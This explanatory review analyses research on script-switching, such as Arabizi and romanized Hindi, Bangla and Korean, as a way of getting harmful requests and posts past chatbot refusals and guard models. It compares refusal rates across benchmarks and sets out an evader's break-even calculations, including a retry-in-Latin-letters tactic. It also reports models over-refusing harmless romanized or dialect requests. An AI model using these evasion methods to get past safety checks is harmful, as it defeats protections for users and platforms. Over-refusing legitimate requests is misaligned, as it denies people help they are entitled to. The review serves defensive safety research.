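Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests themselves, without a separate guard model. Such a chatbot in effect classifies requests by answering or refusing them, so researchers can measure the same two rates as for a filter. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) uses H for the share of harmful requests refused (the true positive rate) and B for the share of harmless requests refused (the false positive rate).

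They gave five models 210 harmful and 520 harmless requests in standard Arabic and again in Arabizi, the informal way of typing Arabic in Latin letters:

| Model | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, standard Arabic | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
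| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

All five models got much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the requests were in Arabizi. The gap between their refusal rates for the two kinds of request was 78 to 88 percentage points in standard Arabic and only 8 to 41 in Arabizi. In Arabizi, Fanar let most harmful requests through, while Llama 3 still refused most of them but also refused half of the harmless ones.

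The Arabizi figures are approximate. A language model wrote the Arabizi versions, and annotators rated 22 of 30 sampled versions natural or mostly natural. The automatic judge that labeled refusals agreed with people on only 77.5% of the Arabizi responses they checked, compared with 90% for standard Arabic.

Extra training in standard Arabic carried over only partly to Arabizi. It raised H to 90–93% on a mostly standard-Arabic test, but H on Arabizi still ranged from 35% to 89%.

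### A missing refusal isn't enough

An evader's chance of getting a useful answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(useful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(useful answer | no refusal)

Suppose a model refuses only 2% of romanized requests but understands them so poorly that only 10% of its other replies are useful. The evader succeeds 9.8% of the time. If a second model refuses 60% but answers 80% of the rest usefully, the evader succeeds 32% of the time. The evader succeeds more than three times as often with the second model, although it looks much safer when judged by refusals alone.

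Whether the system understands romanized text matters less for a hate-speech filter than for a chatbot, since human readers can usually understand the post even if the filter can't. With a chatbot, romanization can lower both the refusal rate and the quality of the answers. In the test by Kabir and colleagues, Command A+ labeled 87.8% of unsafe romanized Bangla prompts as safe, but a high rate of missed harm doesn't by itself show that an evader would get useful answers.

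Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that weren't effective refusals of harmful requests. Only 25 were harmful. Nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe. Ten of the 44 were responses to Arabizi requests, too few to show whether confusion is more common in responses to such requests.

### Very high and very low rates in *Minionese*

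In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. They machine-translated the requests, then transliterated them into Latin letters for most languages and Cyrillic for Romance languages such as French. They counted an attack as successful if WildGuard, an automatic judge, didn't classify the reply as a refusal.

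| Language and model | Not refused, ordinary translation | Not refused, transliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 15% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya Expanse | 14% | 98% |
| Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 0% |

The rate for transliterated text was also 97% for Chinese on Llama and 84% for Arabic on Aya, but 0% for French. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends more on a language's usual script than on how much training data exists for it.

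The low figures are hard to believe, though. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change very little, and it's unclear why Qwen would go from refusing a quarter of the requests to refusing all of them. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. On Qwen, the 0% for Yoruba is supposed to be 38 points below the English rate, so the English rate would be 38%. But the rate for romanized Russian is supposed to be 48 points below the English rate, which would make it -10%.

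### Does a coherent reply show understanding?

To rule out garbled output, Ifebi and colleagues discarded replies that were very short, contained invalid characters, or weren't recognizably in English or the language of the request. Nearly every reply passed, and they take this to confirm that the missing refusals were real safety failures.

These checks can't detect a fluent answer to the wrong question. Suppose someone asks in romanized Korean how to repot a plant, and the model replies in good English with a recipe for soup. The reply passes every check and isn't a refusal, so if the request had been harmful, the reply would have counted as a successful attack.

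There is good reason to suspect that this happened often in Korean. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested how well Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model in *Minionese*, translates into English. The scores measure similarity in meaning to a human translation, and higher is better:

| Language | Usual script | Romanized |
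|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |

Llama 3.1 refused only 1% of the romanized Korean requests, but a model that translates romanized Korean this badly probably can't give useful answers to many of them. The romanized Chinese in *Minionese* also loses information because it has no tone marks, so "mai shu" could mean "buy books" or "sell books". The Hindi score of 0.42 suggests that the model understood part of the text, so some of the Hindi requests it didn't refuse may have received useful answers.

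### Harmless tasks in *IndicJR*

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian model Sarvam 1. In the structured-output track, a model has to mark each request "refuse", "comply" or "abstain" in a fixed format and give a reason. The average attack success rate was 75.5% in native scripts and 41.6% in Latin letters. The rate was lower in Latin letters for every language, by 23 points (Tamil) to 43 points (Urdu).

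However, the tasks behind these figures were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri surrounded Wikipedia passages with the kind of pushy instructions that attackers use, and counted an attack as successful if the model complied.

A response could also count as a success without the model understanding the passage. In one of their examples, an Odia text explains that a door helps to close an entrance and protects a house. The model marked it "comply" and gave as its reason that the text provides geographic and population details.

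Sarvam 1 is another example. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized Indian languages mixed with English, describes Sarvam 1 as one of several Indian models whose abilities fail on romanized text. But its success rate in *IndicJR* was about 96% overall and hardly changed with romanization.

A reply in the wrong format counts as abstaining, so a model that misunderstands romanized text could look safer. The study doesn't break down refusals and abstentions by script, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from this. The published rates also don't seem to describe the same set of replies, since Llama 3.1 405B's success rate of 92% and abstention rate of 40% add up to more than 100%.

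Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop mainly to tokenizers splitting romanized text into different pieces. That explanation is weak because the correlation between the change in success rate and the change in tokens per character was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

In the free-text track, a reply to one of these harmless tasks counted as a successful attack unless it contained a refusal phrase. Success rates were between 93% and 100% for all 12 models, which is desirable because the tasks were harmless. This track didn't compare scripts, and the rates were too high for it to detect much of an increase.

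The benchmark contains openly harmful requests, but the script comparison excludes them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mention one harmful Odia request that several models answered when it was written in Odia script but often refused when it was in Latin letters. They give no rates, so this evidence is only anecdotal.

### How definitions turn one weakness into opposite results

If a model misunderstands romanized text, this tends to raise the success rate in *Minionese* and can lower it in *IndicJR*:

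| Model's reply to a romanized request | *Minionese* | *IndicJR*, structured output |
|---|---|---|
| Understands and does the task | Success | Success |
| Answers a different question fluently | Success | Success if marked "comply" |
| Reports that there is no text to work on | Depends on the judge | Not a success |
| Uses the wrong format | Not applicable | Not a success |
| Recognizes the request and refuses | Not a success | Not a success |

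Pattnayak and Chowdhuri observed the case in the third row. When they reviewed unnecessary refusals, they found replies that wrongly stated that the user hadn't provided any text.

The Arabic results show how both benchmarks could be right. *Minionese* measures roughly 1 − H, the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse. The structured track of *IndicJR* is closer to 1 − B, because its tasks are harmless. Here are both quantities for ALLaM:

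| ALLaM 7B | Standard Arabic | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 89.2% | 55.0% |

Latin letters make ALLaM worse at both parts of its task. They make it more vulnerable by the first measure and only seem to make it safer by the second. Of the other four models in the Arabic study, all but Fanar show the same pattern.

Definitions can therefore explain why the two benchmarks show opposite effects, but not how large either effect is. The benchmarks share only one language, Hindi, and no model. A proper comparison would require running the same harmful requests in both scripts on the same models, and recording separately whether each reply is a refusal, whether it addresses the request and whether it gives useful help. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, already scores whether a reply is related to the request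 separately from whether it's safe and whether it's a refusal.

### Representing harm without refusing

Ifebi and colleagues also looked inside the three models to find out why refusals fail. They distinguish a model that doesn't represent the harm in a request from one that represents it but still doesn't refuse.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations must contain information that separates the two.

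They measured refusal differently. They took the average activations for English requests that a model refused, subtracted the average for those it answered, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction r. For a new request with activations h, they treat refusal as a threshold decision:

refuse if r · h > τ

Suppose the refusal threshold τ is 1. A harmful request in English scores 1.5, so the model refuses. The same request in Turkish scores 0.6, so the model answers, even though the probe still classifies it as harmful. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation. If the probe also fails to classify the request as harmful, the harm representation has failed.

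The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for languages with a fair amount of training data, including Turkish and Hindi, but fell close to chance (0.5) for Yoruba and Zulu in the models' later layers. The models therefore seem to represent harm in many languages in which they often fail to refuse. However, each harmless request was made by replacing the dangerous phrases in a harmful one, so a probe may partly recognize particular words rather than harm.

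The reported measurements cover only ordinary translations. Ifebi and colleagues state that romanization makes the harm representation collapse, but they present no internal measurements of romanized text. If they're right, many of the 97% to 99% rates are less alarming than they look, because a model that no longer represents the harmful part of a request has probably lost much of the request's meaning too. A model that understands the request, represents the harm and answers anyway is more useful to an evader.

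Verma and colleagues identified the internal units that respond mainly to one language, then compared the units for native-script and romanized versions of the same sentences. In Llama 3 8B, of the units found for either version, only about 25% were found for both. Shuffling the words instead left an overlap of about 60%.

They suggest that a change of script might send a request through different parts of the model and so change its safety behavior. They didn't measure refusals, so this is still a hypothesis. They also argue that larger models understand romanized text and merely process it separately. Their translation scores support this for Russian but not for Korean.

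### When Latin letters help a model understand

Romanization doesn't always reduce understanding. In August 2026, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five models to explain 53 Bangla insults to a student who had been called one of them. Annotators judged whether each explanation was correct:

| Model | Correct, Bangla script | Correct, romanized |
|---|---|---|
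| gpt-oss-120b | 79.25% | 96.23% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 90.57% | 90.57% |
| qwen3.7-flash | 90.57% | 79.25% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 94.34% | 77.36% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.57% | 75.47% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained 42 of the 53 words correctly in Bangla script and 51 in Latin letters. It got only two romanized words wrong, so at most two went from right to wrong. McNemar's test therefore gives a statistic of at least 6.2, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain, though a repeat run would be a better check. Habib and colleagues think the model saw more Latin-script text in training, but they didn't test this. The result is unusual, since all seven models that Jawad and colleagues tested did worse on romanized Bangla.

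The study doesn't show that romanization helps anyone evade refusals, because a chatbot can reasonably explain an insult to its target. Habib and colleagues also counted how often a model repeated the insult. The rate rose from 92.8% to 95.5% with romanization, but an explanation can repeat an insult without endorsing it.

Another test by Habib and colleagues suggests that models can appear safe because they misunderstand a request. When the researchers put spaces between the letters of Bangla insults, the models repeated the words only 68.7% of the time. They call this a "containment mirage", because the models often failed to recognize the word. But misunderstanding can't fully explain why models repeat fewer insults. In English, the same change cut repetition by 48 points but correct explanations by only 9, so the models must often have understood a word without repeating it.

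### Which models the findings describe

*Minionese* covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the Arabic refusal study has 9 billion. *IndicJR* includes some much larger models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, but they are no longer among the strongest. Habib and colleagues call their five models "frontier" but acknowledge that most are cheaper "flash" and "mini" versions. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so their refusal rates don't describe those models.

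Some newer models handle romanized text well. Sharma and colleagues present a romanized Hindi passage by Claude Opus 4.8 as natural writing that doesn't sound translated. In Khullar and colleagues' triage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only about 3 points on romanized messages. Neither study tested refusals.

A newer model can still refuse too much when the language is less familiar. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, reports that a recent model with extra safety measures refused questions about what everyday Iraqi words mean but answered everything in standard Arabic. The questions differed in dialect, not script.

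A model that understands romanized text better should make fewer such mistakes, but its answers would also be more useful to someone trying to evade a classifier. Unless it also gets better at refusing romanized requests, a more capable model could be easier to exploit this way than the small models in *Minionese*.

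## How the threat models differ and where script-switching is a realistic threat

Switching scripts saves an evader the work of a crafted attack, but it can cost readers. A homoglyph leaves a message readable to everyone who could read it before, whereas a message in Latin letters reaches only people who can read the language that way. The table compares the two approaches, drawing on the tests in earlier sections:

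| | Script-switching | Crafted perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the classifier | None | None for random look-alikes, the model's internals for gradients |
| Queries per text | 0 | 0 to about 350 |
| Skill | Typing in a second script, or pasting from a converter | From pasting text to programming a search |
| Visibility to readers | Obvious, but normal where people already write that way | None for homoglyphs, obvious for leetspeak |
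| Share of text changed | Every letter | Often a few percent of characters |
| Audience | People who read the second script | Nearly everyone who reads the original |
| Available variants | One or two scripts, but many informal spellings | Very many |
| Ease of reversal | Simple rules for an official alphabet, a trained converter for informal spelling | A lookup table for common look-alikes, harder for misspellings |
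| Harm to innocent users if the defender blocks it | High: about 83% of Hindi messages in the WhatsApp data use Latin letters | Low in English, higher in Kazakh, where 5.2% of human passages contain stray Latin letters |

How easily a defender can reverse the variants matters more than how many there are. If 20 letters in a message each have one look-alike, there are about a million ways to write it, but a table that maps each look-alike to its original letter reverses them all. A five-word romanized message with three common spellings per word has only 243 forms, but no simple table covers them.

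The small number of scripts helps the defender. No third script is widely read among Hindi speakers, so if a filter handles Hindi well in both Devanagari and Latin letters, an evader has to go back to changing individual letters or words.

The simplest defense, flagging unusual characters, doesn't work for the attack in the last row. Romanized Hindi uses ordinary Latin letters, so the filter has to classify what the message means.

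### Do real attackers choose cheap methods?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. The paper's search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no incident caused by the optimized inputs that researchers study.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

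The detector's failures on unusual pages resemble a script switch more than a search for the best homoglyph, because Romanized Bangla is similarly unfamiliar to a guard trained only on Bangla script. But the maker of an unusual page may not have wanted to confuse the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers couldn't predict.

The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed only 320 queries but were the last of the top four teams to finish, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defenses and found that only three gave a cost in money and none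 counted people's time. For someone who already types in Latin letters, a script switch takes no extra time.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than optimized ones and just as hard to stop. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model.

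### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They compared how many queries an outsider could send to these people's systems with how many the attacks in published papers needed:

| Queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
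|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the papers assume that an attacker can make a moderate number of queries, which few systems allow. Even fewer systems give access to the model's internals. Only 4.1% of practitioners reported the access that a gradient attack requires, while 34.6% reported enough for an attack that relies on the model's outputs.

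Neither script-switching nor a search works against a system that accepts no text from outsiders, because the evader has to submit at least the message. Script-switching has an advantage over a search when outsiders can submit text but can't see the result, and 7.4% of practitioners reported this combination.

None of this research covered scripts. The survey covers AI systems of all kinds, and about three-quarters of the participants' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America, so it may describe Hindi or Arabic moderation poorly. It also measures which attacks are possible rather than which ones people use.

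The case studies have a different weakness, because they may miss successful attacks that leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't rule out real attackers computing gradients. Deliberate script-switching would be at least as hard to detect, since a romanized post that gets past a filter looks like any other romanized post. Attackers' general preference for low-effort methods makes deliberate script-switching plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

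### How many readers a switch costs

Suppose everyone in an audience reads Bangla script and a share r also reads Bangla in Latin letters. A filter passes a message with probability p₁ in Bangla script and p₂ in Latin letters. Out of 1,000 people, the expected number of readers is 1,000 × p₁ without switching and 1,000 × r × p₂ with it. Switching therefore gains readers only if

r > p₁ / p₂

Kabir and colleagues found that PolyGuard passed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. The break-even point is 0.327 / 0.604, so more than 54% of the audience must read the romanized form. The same calculation gives very different results for other systems in their test:

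| System | Passed in Bangla script | Passed when romanized | Share of audience that must read Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | More than 48% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | More than 54% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | More than 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | More than 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | Impossible |

Against Llama Guard 3, switching loses readers even if the whole audience reads Latin letters.

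This is an illustration, not a forecast. It applies pass rates for chatbot requests to social media posts and assumes the evader's messages pass at those average rates. It also assumes everyone who can read a published post reads it, and it ignores user reports and penalties for blocked posts.

A writer who starts in Bangla script and switches only after a block can do better. Of 1,000 unsafe messages, PolyGuard would block at least 277 in Bangla script that it would pass in Latin letters. If 40% of a 1,000-person audience reads the romanized form, the expected number of readers is:

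- 327 for Bangla script only
- 242 for Latin letters only
- at least 438 for Bangla script first, then Latin letters if the filter blocks it

This approach has no 54% threshold, and any readers of the romanized form are a gain. But the writer has to notice the block, and the failed attempt gives the platform a record to examine.

Romanization can also increase the audience. If only a fraction a of potential readers can read the native script, switching gains readers when r / a > p₁ / p₂. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are very similar but usually written in different scripts, so a post in Latin letters may reach speakers of both, which could be a good reason to romanize it even without a filter.

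### Habit or evasion?

Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters, began as a workaround for devices and programs that didn't support Arabic script well, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) adds that many Arabic speakers are bilingual, which also makes Latin letters a natural choice.

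A small Algerian study gives some evidence about how abusive commenters choose a script. For *The Online Behaviour of the Algerian Abusers in Social Media Networks*, Abainia (2022) collected 600 abusive Facebook comments, each by a different user, and examined 200 of their profiles. Algerians on social media use Arabic and Latin letters interchangeably, and the script of an abusive comment generally didn't depend on the script of the post it answered. On political subjects, though, most abusers wrote in Arabic script. Some users with names in Arabic script wrote only in that script.

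This looks more like habit than evasion. Most of the abusers in political arguments used the formal script, even though those arguments are an obvious place to try to avoid a filter. Some commenters did disguise indecent words, but by changing letters within them.

However, Abainia didn't ask the users about their reasons or measure how Facebook moderated the two scripts. If its filters were equally poor at both, an evader had no reason to switch. The study also includes only comments that were still online, and it has no comparison group of polite commenters, so we can't tell whether abusers choose scripts differently from anyone else.

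Even researchers who study evasion have trouble deciding whether to count romanized text as evasion. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in four languages through interviews, discussion groups and a survey of 562 social media users. Its table of evasion tactics includes Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English, but gives "ease and convenience" as the reason, which describes a habit rather than an attempt to evade moderation.

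The same report has a clearer case of deliberate switching, though between two languages that both use Latin letters. Some Quechua speakers in South America told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish when they expected moderation, because platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. As with a script switch, the writer picks an ordinary way of writing that the filter handles badly.

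Users of dotless Arabic also said openly that they wanted to avoid moderation, but they revived an unusual style of writing to do it. None of these studies documents anyone resending a blocked post, word for word, in another everyday script.

The text alone doesn't reveal the writer's motive. Evtimov and colleagues describe this as a general problem in machine learning, because an unfamiliar input could be an attack or a genuine input that the developers hadn't expected.

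To detect deliberate script-switching, a platform could convert a user's blocked post to the other script and check whether their next post matches it. A match would be good evidence of a deliberate switch, but not of abuse, because people also try to get harmless posts past a mistaken filter.

### What each diagnosis implies for the defender

If script-switching is an attack, the sensible response is to make it harder. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop accepting inputs after several bad ones, because attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt even when they knew every detail of the model. A text filter could do this by limiting how often an account can retry after a block.

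If the problem is a coverage failure, the developer needs better data and people who know the language. Elswah and colleagues report that few Arabizi datasets exist for training classifiers. Much of the Tamil training text comes from formal sources such as government documents, while people online often write the spoken language in Latin letters. A developer who only romanized the government documents would get the right script but still miss much of the everyday vocabulary.

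The costs favor fixing coverage first. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a "robust" one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same and training is free, the robust model is worthwhile when

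z < A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it makes more errors overall. A larger loss is acceptable if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error. But robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against it.

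Teaching a classifier a second script is a much better trade-off, since it didn't lower the score on the first script in the Bangla guard experiments. The calculation by Raff and colleagues also counts robustness as useful only against attacks, but better handling of romanized text helps everyone who writes that way, so it can be worthwhile even if nobody is trying to evade the filter.

Better coverage won't stop a determined evader. A language-technology researcher who had worked at a tech company told Elswah that users have to keep inventing disguises because the models learn the old ones. But Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenses against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

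### Reports, reviewers and account records

A platform may still block a message that gets past its text classifier. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, and the upper ones can stop many attacks without deep learning. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker has to get through all four. Switching scripts doesn't hide other signs of spam, such as an account sending hundreds of messages an hour.

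Readers can report what the software misses. In a survey of 111 social media users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, Elswah found that more than 74% had reported content to a platform, and about half of those users were dissatisfied with the response. Some users organized mass reports to get harassing content removed. Mass reporting can also silence someone who has broken no rule, so a large number of reports doesn't prove abuse.

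Reports help only if the reviewer can read the post. According to Elswah, companies assign moderators content from anywhere in the Arab world, despite large differences between dialects. Moderators told researchers for the Internet Society Foundation that most mistakes came from not understanding the language.

Machine translation is an imperfect substitute. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath showed people Facebook posts in Mandarin and in automatic English translation. Readers of the translations judged the posts' harmfulness differently. The problem may be worse for romanized text, since the translation models in the Urdu and Bangla tests usually translated it less well.

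A platform can use an account's history as well as the message itself. A former Meta policy employee told Elswah that the company can reduce the visibility of accounts that frequently break its rules. This penalty doesn't depend on the script of the latest post, but earlier violations count only if they were detected.

But account penalties can multiply a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who has at least three of ten messages flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.0% of safe Bangla prompts written in Bangla script and 19.8% of those written in Latin letters. If false flags occurred independently at these rates, the rule would suspend about 1 in 9,000 innocent people who write in Bangla script and almost one in three who romanize. Real errors tend to cluster by topic and writing style, so the actual figures would differ. An operator should measure false flags in each script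 before penalizing accounts for flagged messages.

User profiles are a weaker signal of abuse. Abainia hoped they could help identify abusers and found that 57% of the 200 abusers used pseudonyms and many posted selfies and football news. Plenty of polite people do the same, and without a comparison group, these traits can't distinguish abusers from other users.

### Where switching scripts would work

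Abuse aimed at a group within a bilingual community is the most realistic case on social media. Where romanized Hindi is common, a writer can switch to it without losing many readers or seeming odd. The targets can also read the post and report it. The risk is greatest when they understand it but the platform's reviewers don't.

Harassment of one person is just as realistic if the target reads the second script. The sender needs only one reader, rather than 54% of an audience, and often knows from earlier conversations how that person writes. Bystanders can't see a private message to report it, so the platform depends on the target's report or an automatic check.

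Spammers usually know less about their readers. They need to reach many people, and a message in the wrong script is wasted on anyone who can't read it easily. Sending in bulk also exposes them to checks on volume and links. Where businesses already romanize, though, romanized spam can look normal. Abainia reproduces an Algerian phone company's advertisement that mixes French with Arabic in Latin letters. Blocking that style would also block legitimate advertising.

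A student who cheats has to get past both the detector and a teacher. In Kazakhstan, homoglyphs are a more realistic threat than script-switching for now, because a teacher would notice an essay in Latin letters. That could change if schools accept both alphabets during a transition, since an essay converted to Latin letters would then not look suspicious.

In chatbot misuse, the user is writing for the model and can try again in another script if the first attempt fails. No bystander sees the exchange, so the operator has to rely on guard models, the chatbot's own refusals and account records. Script-switching is therefore a realistic threat wherever the model can give useful answers to romanized text.

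Languages with only one script in common use offer much less opportunity for script-switching. An English speaker could write "How are you?" as "Хау ар ю?", but few English readers would understand it and nobody would take it for normal typing. On social media, this is closer to leetspeak than to romanized Hindi, because it is a disguise that readers must decode. A chatbot may still be able to read such text, so its developers can't limit their tests to the scripts people normally use for a language.
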